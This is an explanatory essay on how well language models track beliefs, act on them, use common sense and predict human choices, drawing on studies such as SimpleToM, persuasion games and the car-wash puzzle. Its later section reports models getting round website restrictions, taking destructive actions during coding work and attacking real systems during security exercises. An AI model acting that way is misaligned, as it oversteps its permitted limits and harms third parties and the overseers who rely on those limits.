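Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. The temporoparietal junction, a brain area above and behind the ear, is more active when people read about false beliefs than when they read about false photographs. *Taking common ground into account*, a brain-imaging study, found this difference on both sides of the brain. The usual interpretation is that people have machinery specialised for thinking about minds. But *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a review of such studies,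 notes that researchers have also linked the area to perspectives that aren't mental. *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* describes Josef Perner and Susan Leekam's argument that part of the area, on the left side of the brain, responds to differences in perspective in general.

A brain scan shows how active an area is, while copying an attention head's output shows what the head contributes to the model's answer. A brain area could be more active for beliefs than for photographs and still perform the same function for both. So the contrast between specialised brains and general-purpose language models may be smaller than it looks.

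If a model solves the Sally-Anne task with components it also uses to keep track of lists in Python, passing the task is weaker evidence of theory of mind than psychologists intended. The model may only be distinguishing an outdated record from a current one. That ability would help a driver judge whether a pedestrian knows the lights have changed, but it is only a small part of predicting what the pedestrian will do.

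A model of a mind can still be made of general parts. Baker and colleagues' food-truck model is one, even though it relies on Bayes' rule, which works just as well for medical tests. A belief differs from a photograph mainly in its connections to other things. Alice's belief will lead her to Elm Avenue if she is hungry, and a call from Bob would change it. The photograph doesn't lead to any action, and unlike her belief it is accurate, because it shows where the truck used to be.

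We would therefore learn more from evidence of those connections than from evidence of specialised parts. GPT-4o did poorly when Muchovej and colleagues tested its behaviour for them. The best sign of them inside a model comes from another result by Zhu and colleagues, who took the direction they had found using questions about belief and used it to steer Mistral on questions about what a character would do next. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 30 to 40 per cent, so its representations of beliefs had at least some influence on its predictions of behaviour.

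Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without writing out any reasoning first. A reasoning model can write "Alice didn't see the truck move" before it answers and then refer back to that sentence, so some of the steps that researchers found inside the older models may now take place in the written reasoning.

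## Can AI systems act on what others believe?

If Alice didn't see the taco truck move, a friend who knows this can phone her before she drives to the wrong street. A friend who knows but doesn't think to call is much less use to her. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others think or do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't safely assume a language model with the first ability will use it, as we normally would with a person, and that most tests measure only the first. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap".

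### Losing to a player who always plays rock

Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a program that made the same move every time. A win earned one point, a tie nothing, and a loss cost a point. They scored each model by its regret, which measures how far it fell short of perfect play:

regret per round = (best possible score − actual score) / number of rounds

A player choosing moves at random would average zero points, and so have a regret of 1. Llama 2 70B Chat, from 2023, predicted its opponent's next move correctly 92 per cent of the time but had a regret of 0.86, so it played only slightly better than at random. Mixtral 8x7B, from the same year, predicted correctly 97 per cent of the time and had a regret of 0.54. A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.08.

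In rock-paper-scissors, playing all three moves equally often is a good defence against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it makes no sense against an opponent who has played rock fifty times in a row.

A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had the opposite problem. It chose its moves well, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 64 per cent of its opponent's moves. It did badly against an opponent that played tit for tat, with a regret of 0.91. Newer models seem to adapt better, as GPT-5 did in Sohail and colleagues' games.

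The simple program did well without representing anything its opponent believed or wanted. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by what a system achieves, not how it does so.

### Mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for a similar gap in everyday situations. In one of their stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions:

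1. Is Mary likely to know about the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. She pays for them. Was that reasonable?

The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to work out that nobody can see into a closed can. Three people checked each story, and the researchers kept only the 1,147 of 3,600 that all three approved. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

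| | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o's score on the last question is far below chance, so it was not simply guessing. It seems to have judged people like Mary by facts they didn't know. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it wrote at length about the danger and gave the same answer, without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

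The question about reasonableness is a little ambiguous, because a model could take it to mean whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. The question about what Mary will do is clearer, but GPT-5 still answered it wrong more than a third of the time. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently. By Riemer and colleagues' definition, all three test only literal theory of mind, since the model just has to predict and judge Mary's behaviour. Models can therefore fail to use information they have about a person even when they don't have to act themselves.

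### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, had people and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, play a persuasion game. In one round, the persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A from three AI policy proposals. Each proposal affects safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the listener is missing four.

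The listener starts out preferring C. If she learns that A would speed up development, which she likes, and that C would make AI less safe, she will switch to A. But if she also learns that B would increase both speed and trust, she will choose B. The persuader has to reveal two of the missing facts and keep quiet about the other two, so telling her everything fails, as does telling her nothing. If a persuader picks n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is:

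P(success) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first term is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent, with six facts.

The persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted in half of the games, and had to find out by asking in the other half. In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and always chose what best served its assigned values. In the second, people played the listener with assigned values, and in the third they used their own values. The table shows each persuader's success rate as a percentage.

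| Listener | o3, mind hidden | People, mind hidden | o3, mind visible | People, mind visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| Person with assigned values | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| Person with own values | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

When o3 wasn't told the program's mental state, it did no better than chance. The team's earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), had found that people also beat o1-preview at this task. People asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. o3 seems to have revealed too many facts before learning enough about the program.

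Against human listeners, however, o3 clearly did better than the human persuaders when it could see what the listeners knew and wanted. When that information was hidden, it did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It also asked almost no questions, averaging 0.4 in the hidden games with assigned values, where it still persuaded half of its listeners.

To find out how, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen if given the same facts as the human listeners. Both o3 and the human persuaders would have persuaded the program in 2 per cent of those games, so neither was relying on a precise choice of facts. People are easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. They volunteer what they want, for example by asking which option is best for the environment. When two options looked equally good, the program stuck with its first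 choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader. People can also change their minds about what matters. For example, o3 tried to persuade one listener that tight safety controls often hide problems.

The listeners with assigned values don't seem to have been fooled. Their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better 19 per cent of the time. The results for the third experiment are less certain. Moore and colleagues discarded 224 of its 422 games because the listener's first choice didn't match the values they had given in a survey, and o3's 94 per cent comes from 18 games.

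### Influence without mind-reading

Persuading people is weak evidence that a persuader, human or AI, has worked out what they think. An advertiser can persuade millions of people without knowing what each of them believes. The people being persuaded contribute to the result, much as people in a crowd make room for a robot that hasn't predicted they will.

Readable conversation can mislead in the same way. *Mind or Message?* (2026) had language models negotiate with each other and report what they thought about their partners. A model correctly predicted its partner's stated beliefs about it 72.5 per cent of the time, but those beliefs were accurate only 51.2 per cent of the time. The models followed the conversation much better than the facts it was supposed to reveal.

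Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive strategies, while people can also use a model of how beliefs and desires cause choices. The game involves two tasks: finding out what the listener, a program, thinks and working out which facts would change its choice. But when o3 was shown what the program believed and wanted, it did the second task nearly three times as well as people. This makes it hard to argue that o3 had no grasp of how beliefs and desires lead to choices, though it may have just matched the listed preferences to the proposals.

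### Creating a false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can bring about beliefs without talking to anyone. The player moves people and objects between rooms, and people believe only what they have seen. One goal might be that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, while she is actually in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The solution takes three steps:

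1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception.

This is the Sally-Anne story with the player in Anne's position. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions, to compare answering with acting. The table gives the success rates of the four strongest models, all from 2025, and of 40 people on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

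| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

The models were almost equally good at answering questions, but differed widely when they had to act. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best on the questions and worst at acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but its success at one was a poor predictor of its success at the other on the same task. It completed 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, and failed 62 whose questions it got right.

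GPT-5's result shows that a language model can plan several steps ahead to give someone a particular belief. This doesn't contradict the persuasion study, because in Slater and colleagues' task the characters go wherever the player sends them and the player always knows what they have seen. The task resembles the games in which o3 was shown its listener's state of mind and did well. The comparison with people is rough, because the human players used a click-and-drag version, after people in a pilot had struggled with a text version, and had to pass two practice tasks to take part. GPT-5's success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did.

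In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a model share a simulated house, where each has private information and can send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered an average of 45 per cent of questions about each other's knowledge correctly. However, the researchers generated those tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, a Gemini Pro model showed the opposite pattern, succeeding in 39 per cent of its attempts but answering only 28 per cent of the questions correctly.

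### Choosing the same word

In Rocca and colleagues' coordination game, two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. They have to pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know who the other is, they should choose "stitches", which suits both professions.
- If only the tailor knows, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, and the tailor should realise this.
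- If neither knows, both should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. When just one player knew, most of the 13 other models, which were smaller, made that choice only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, usually because the player who knew more didn't allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to consider what the other player knew.

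The researchers used only ten scenarios. They also did not test people, so it is hard to say whether "bicycle" is the obvious choice. Two strangers might just as reasonably settle on "stitches" because it fits with both of the other words.

### Knowing what one doesn't know

A player may also need to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 language models and ten people in a game, each with one teammate and two opponents. Objects move between containers while players enter and leave a room. The player being tested can ask somebody what is in a container, tell somebody what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling carries a half-point penalty. Someone must then say what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point.

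If the teammate missed a change, the player should tell him about it, and if he already knows, the player should pass. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched people. But when the player had left the room and the contents might have changed since, no model did notably better than chance without reasoning. The models acted as if they still knew what was in the container. People did about equally well in both situations. With reasoning, several recent models also matched people when the player had left the room, and they tended to do better when they referred to themselves as "I" than as "you". Ackerman notes that children seem to develop a comparable awareness of their own ignorance only after the age of five.

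The scoring makes this failure look somewhat worse than it is. Asking loses a player half a point and a correct answer earns one, so a player who thinks the contents probably haven't changed does better to pass. But six of the models also did poorly when Ackerman simply questioned them about their own knowledge, averaging 61.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for questions about what the teammate knew.

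### Are these failures really social?

The models may have failed because they lost track of a long text, planned badly or misunderstood the instructions, rather than because they reason badly about other minds. This is probably true for rock, paper, scissors. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, exactly what its opponent was about to play, it still had a regret of 0.24, three times that of the simple program. The model no longer had to infer anything about its opponent, so its difficulty was in working out the winning reply from a long record of the game.

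The stories in SimpleToM are only two sentences long, so memory can't explain the failures. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, of its own answer about what the person knew, its accuracy rose from 67 to 97 per cent at predicting what the person would do and from 25 to 84 per cent at judging whether that behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42 per cent on the judgement question. General advice to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. It seems that Claude could tell Mary was unaware of the mould but often didn't use this unless reminded. Using such facts without a reminder is part of what we expect from someone with a theory of mind.

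Ackerman tested the objection most directly. He replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and kept the rules and scoring the same. For models answering without reasoning, accuracy rose from 53 to 92 per cent on gaps in their own knowledge, and from 64 to 97 per cent on whether a teammate's belief was true or false. These models had evidently understood the rules and could choose the right action once they were told what each player knew or believed. Adding irrelevant events to the stories had little effect on them, but adding changes in what people knew or believed made some of them less accurate, which suggests that the difficulty was in tracking mental states.

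Two of Ackerman's results fit this explanation less well. The models rarely deceived opponents when doing so would have helped them, and the list raised their success only from 15 to 29 per cent. They also answered 99.7 per cent of ordinary false-belief questions about the teammate correctly, but often made mistakes when they had to act. Typically, they told the teammate something he already believed, which may reflect a tendency to help too readily rather than a failure to track his beliefs.

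The other studies separate planning from social reasoning less well. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that the models could complete when everyone shared all their information, so trouble moving around the house can't explain the failures. But sharing everything also removes the need to plan who should tell what to whom. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, limited memory or the program's unhelpful replies could explain why o3 failed when it couldn't see its listener's values and knowledge. One way to find out would be to make o3 ask about these before it could reveal anything. If it then did as well as when it could see them, its main weakness would be failing to recognise how much it still had to find out.

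## Do AI systems have common sense, and do they grasp what people intend?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that speakers leave unsaid because they assume listeners share it. For example, someone who asks the way to a car wash doesn't add that she will be bringing a car. A listener who lacks common sense may know what she wants but still fail to predict what she will do.

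Common sense is hard to test because people seldom write down what everyone knows. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that an object too big for one container won't fit into a smaller one. Nobody has a complete list of such facts to draw test questions from. Published tests are also subject to contamination, as the false-belief stories are.

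### The Winograd schema

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of paired sentences. He took the idea from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second sentence has "advocated" in place of "feared", and the test-taker must say who "they" refers to in each.

Grammatically, "they" could refer to either group in both sentences, so a reader has to consider why a council would refuse a permit. Councilmen who fear violence have a reason to refuse, whereas the demonstrators' own fears would rarely give the council one. The council would also have a reason if the demonstrators advocated violence, but not if the council itself favoured it. Readers choose the group that makes the refusal reasonable, usually without noticing that there was a choice.

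The questions come in pairs so that programs can't score well by using shortcuts. A program that always picks the nearest noun gives the same answer to both questions in a pair, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Levesque and his colleagues planned to ask only one question from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program would average 50 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for people.

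In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems got 58 per cent on a set of similar pronoun questions. By November 2019, a language model with extra training on such problems had reached 90.1 per cent on the standard collection of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, concluded that a system could solve it without having common sense. Simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A system can pick the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. The sentences had also been online for years, so models could have seen them in training. When other researchers corrected for leaked knowledge, leftover clues and lenient scoring, the models' results dropped sharply.

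Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email to one of the organisers. He expected engineers to find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

### Walk or drive?

The best-known common-sense puzzle of 2026 started as a post on the social network Mastodon. In February, a user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk.

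The purpose of this trip is to get the car to the car wash, which Kévin didn't say because nobody would think it needed saying. Walking would be good advice for most errands, including buying a gift card there.

Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, put the question to 53 of them that month. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 answered correctly at the first attempt. Only Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three versions of Gemini were right in all ten further attempts. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2, were wrong every time. Claude Opus 4.5's answer was to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive", on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeats it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

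Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question by pressing one of two buttons, and 71.5 per cent correctly chose "drive". The others presumably knew that the car had to be at the car wash to be cleaned, but answered too fast. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a person lacks the knowledge, and the same caution should apply to models.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that the puzzle no longer works because models have learned it. Yet in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models that included GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. Results also depend heavily on the surrounding instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the puzzle right 20 times out of 20 when given only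 a short guide to structured reasoning. When the same guide was placed inside two longer sets of instructions, the model was right six times with one set and never with the other. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

### Changing one fact

A model might also say "drive" because driving has become its safe answer to questions of this kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, checked for this by going back to Levesque's idea of pairs. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios in two versions that usually differ by a word or two. In one version an unstated requirement rules out the easy option, and in the other it doesn't. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns something too heavy to carry into something that isn't. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four of the five agreed.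 They scored models by selectivity:

selectivity = P(harder option | requirement applies) − P(harder option | requirement removed)

A model that always chose the harder option would be right every time the requirement applied, but its selectivity would be zero. The table shows five of the ten tested models as of July 2026.

| | Chose harder option when required | Chose it when not required | Selectivity |
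|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but this was partly because it was cautious and also applied requirements that weren't there. The human figures slightly overstate how well people did, because the same ratings were also used to choose which scenarios to keep.

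Most of the remaining errors were on questions like the car-wash one, where something has to be at the destination. When that requirement applied, the models chose the right option 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

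Li and colleagues also tested how the distance affects the answers of seven downloadable models from 2025 and 2026. They varied it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated log odds as Trott and colleagues did. Positive values mean that the model gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive".

For a trip to get coffee, the log odds of walking should start positive and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, they should be negative at every distance, because the car has to be there. Instead, both curves fell in much the same way, with the car wash curve lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving there at every distance, but mainly because it hardly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away.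 Its log odds for that coffee trip were 0.9, and needing the car lowered them by about 2.5 on average, enough to make them negative.

So these models weighed the purpose of the trip against the distance, when the purpose alone should have determined the answer. However, the researchers measured the probabilities before the models could write any reasoning, and the models might do better if they could reason first.

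### Hints, irony and indirect requests

In the car-wash puzzle the speaker means what he says and leaves something out. People also say things they don't literally mean. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, although it has the form of a question about ability. "It's cold in here" may be a hint to close the window, and "Lovely weather" in a downpour is a complaint. A listener can interpret such remarks in the same way that an observer infers a goal from an action:

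P(intent | words) ∝ P(words | intent) × P(intent)

Judging what a speaker is likely to want in a given situation depends largely on common sense. A guest who mentions the cold while sitting beside an open window in January probably wants someone to close it, while an estate agent who mentions the cold while inspecting an empty house may just be describing the house.

Language models can handle short written examples well, as GPT-4 did with irony and hints and GPT-5 did with the strange stories. The task is easier in these tests than in conversation, because each story ends with a question that makes it clear there is something to interpret. When a guest says she is cold, the listener has to notice any hint without being asked what she meant.

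An IBM article describes a joke in which the comedian Phil Nguyen told several chatbots that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. They told him it was impossible, and ChatGPT (the article doesn't name the version) suggested that it was a novelty cup. When Nguyen turned the cup over on camera, ChatGPT said it must be reversible. People get the joke without being told that the cup is upside down, because upside-down cups are much more common than useless ones.

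### Ask, guess or carry on

When an instruction leaves something open, a system can ask what the user meant or act on its best guess. Danilevsky observes that people would go crazy if a chatbot always asked, and that they get angry when it jumps to conclusions. A reasonable rule is to ask when

P(guess is wrong) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on her computer, to clear out her old drafts. The agent is 90 per cent sure which folder she means, and answering a question would take her a minute (the figures are invented). If a wrong guess would destroy work that takes her an hour to rewrite, guessing would lose her six minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If she could restore the files in five minutes, guessing would lose her half a minute on average, so the agent should go ahead.

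To apply this rule, a system has to know how unsure it is, but in Ackerman's game models often acted as if they knew what was in a container even though its contents might have changed without their seeing it. A system could also act first and watch for signs of displeasure. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) describes an attempt to detect the reaction "that's not what I meant" from a user's brainwaves.

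Models sometimes carry on with a task that can't work. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that each rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Numbers and practical details make each request look like an ordinary planning problem. A good reply points out the obstacle and offers no plan that ignores it. The table gives the results for four of the 12 models, as percentages of all requests.

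| | Objected | Noticed but complied | Complied without objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 23.8 | 16.1 | 59.7 |

The researchers rewrote requests until a strong model failed on them and kept the ones that were most effective at causing failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They didn't test people. They also included no requests that look impossible but aren't, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in other tests.

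Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but that the wording of the task suppresses it. They took the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked the models about the relevant fact on its own. The models gave a sound answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This is less surprising given that they had already recognised the problem in those cases. The researchers didn't repeat the check on requests where a model had raised no objection, and where it might therefore lack the knowledge.

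Bad guesses matter more when an agent acts on them, since it can delete files as well as give poor advice. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists several tests of this. Mythos Preview failed one of them 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025. In another, which looked for destructive actions during programming work, Mythos Preview's rate was 18 to 25 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's was 40 to 48 per cent. That test used "prefill", which normally means that the testers write the beginning of the model's response and the model continues from there. This probably made mistakes more likely than in normal use.

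Newer models seem to be much less reckless, but these rates measure how often models take such actions, not why. An agent that deletes a folder may have thought the user wanted it gone, or it may have had every indication that she didn't.

### Knowing what someone wants and doing something else

If an employer asks her assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome and he books one to Rome, Georgia, he has misunderstood her. If he gets a low fare to the right city by using a discount code he knows belongs to somebody else, he has understood her request but ignored a limit she would expect him to respect. Better knowledge of geography would prevent only the first mistake.

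Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) provides evidence on this difference. It describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, did things on real websites that it should not have done, with minimal impact. Two of the four kinds of behaviour were ways of getting round a restriction. A model that finds a way round a restriction has usually registered it and understood what the task requires, so it is unlikely to have simply misunderstood the instructions. It may still have mistaken the restriction for a technical obstacle when somebody had put it there to keep visitors out. Another kind, submitting a sensitive form, could easily have come from misjudging the situation.

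In September, the company had reported more serious incidents, in which models doing security exercises acted against real systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. This false information may not fully explain their behavior. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to include clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely.

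In that case, at least, misreading the situation can't fully explain what the model did. It kept to the exercise it had been given, and it may have put finishing the task above a harm it considered possible but not certain. The October cases fit this explanation better than a failure to understand the task, but they don't establish that Claude knew it was acting against anyone's wishes. Such behaviour is also rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that when Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview, it found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses.

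### Isolated gaps or a missing model of everyday life?

Optimists can argue that further training will close the remaining gaps in common sense. Claude Opus 4.5 never solved the car-wash puzzle, but its successor, Opus 4.6, always did. Opper published those results four days after Kévin's post, far too soon for the newer model to have trained on it, so the improvement must have come from something more general. The gaps also look fairly narrow. Li and colleagues found that 14 models averaged 84 per cent on a broader set of questions with hidden requirements.

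Critics can reply that the errors aren't isolated, because a conspicuous detail repeatedly outweighs the purpose of the task. On this view, a system that understood why a car has to be at a car wash could work out a related question about tyres without being taught it separately. When Li and colleagues made the misleading detail less prominent in 19 scenarios, average accuracy rose from 70 to 84 per cent, although the correct answer stayed the same. Attempts to correct the problem tend to overshoot. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal left its accuracy almost unchanged where a requirement applied, and made it invent requirements slightly more often where none did. Of the 12 such combinations of model and instruction that the researchers had planned to test, only one clearly improved selectivity, and only slightly.

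It still seems too strong to call common sense "missing". DeepSeek V4 Pro was as selective as the human raters, and more than a quarter of Opper's 10,000 people got the car wash question wrong despite a lifetime of everyday experience. The models seem to have most of the knowledge but apply it unreliably. In SimpleToM, for example, models correctly answered that Mary hadn't seen the mould but predicted her behaviour as if she had. This unreliability is more systematic than a collection of gaps, but it could still improve with training.

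The two views predict different results on questions that no model has seen. If training is closing gaps, each generation of models should make fewer mistakes on new puzzles as well as famous ones. If developers are only patching the published examples, as Waymo may be doing with its robotaxis through successive recalls, the famous puzzles will become easy while new ones stay about as hard. To find out, researchers would need to keep some paired questions secret and test each new generation on them. Ernest Davis, one of the organisers of the Winograd challenge, wrote 60 more schemas in 2015 and was still keeping them secret in 2022.

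## How well can AI predict what people will choose and judge?

People disagree when they pick between two gambles or judge whether a lie was acceptable, and some of them do things that are hard to defend. To predict their responses, an AI system has to get the disagreements and mistakes right too. Working out what a sensible person would do isn't enough, as it can be for a question with a right answer, such as one about a car wash. Researchers have compared AI predictions with the recorded answers of many thousands of people, and how good the predictions look depends heavily on how the researchers measure accuracy.

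### Keeping score

Suppose three people rate how wrong four actions are, from 0 (fine) to 10 (terrible), and an AI system predicts the average rating for each action. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about your age for a cheaper ticket | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Jumping a queue | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reading a partner's messages | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
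| Keeping a lost wallet | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The forecast has a perfect correlation of 1 with the averages because the two sets of numbers rise together in even steps. But correlation does not measure how far off the numbers are. The forecast is three points too high for the ticket, and it puts the mildest and worst actions three points apart when the real gap is six.

The forecast also can't distinguish Ana from Cleo, since it gives them the same number for every action. It still has a correlation of 0.77 with the 12 individual ratings, because much of the variation is between actions rather than between people. If the system had forecast each action's exact average rating for everyone, it would have missed individual ratings by an average of 1.5 points. On a ten-point scale, a researcher could report that as 85 per cent accuracy, although the forecast would contain nothing specific to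 Ana.

Group averages are usually easier to predict than individuals because personal quirks cancel out. A politician who wants to know how voters will react to a speech may need only the average, but a driver has to predict what a particular pedestrian will do.

For choices between options, researchers often use a different score, the average negative log-likelihood:

score = −(1/T) × Σ log P(option the person chose)

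Here T is the number of choices, and the sum runs over all of them. Lower scores are better, and a system gets them by assigning high probabilities to the options people chose. Giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. The score is easier to interpret as e^(−score), the typical probability that the system assigned to the chosen option.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, the most ambitious attempt so far to predict human choices. They wanted one model that could predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. Most existing models of human thinking are narrower. A model of how people choose between gambles, for example, may not apply to how they learn or plan.

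The researchers first turned 160 experiments into text, covering 60,092 people and more than 10 million choices. In one experiment, people choose between a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of paying 4 points and another that always pays 3. Each person's transcript gives the instructions, then each choice the person made and its outcome.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, to predict the choices. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added numbers, equal to 0.15 per cent of the model's size. The training counted errors in predicting people's choices, but not errors in predicting the wording of the instructions. It took about five days on one graphics processor.

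For every experiment, they kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. One changed the story of a familiar game from spaceships to magic carpets, another added a third slot machine to a game that usually has two, and a third involved logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. The table gives the scores, with the typical probability of the chosen option in brackets.

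| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

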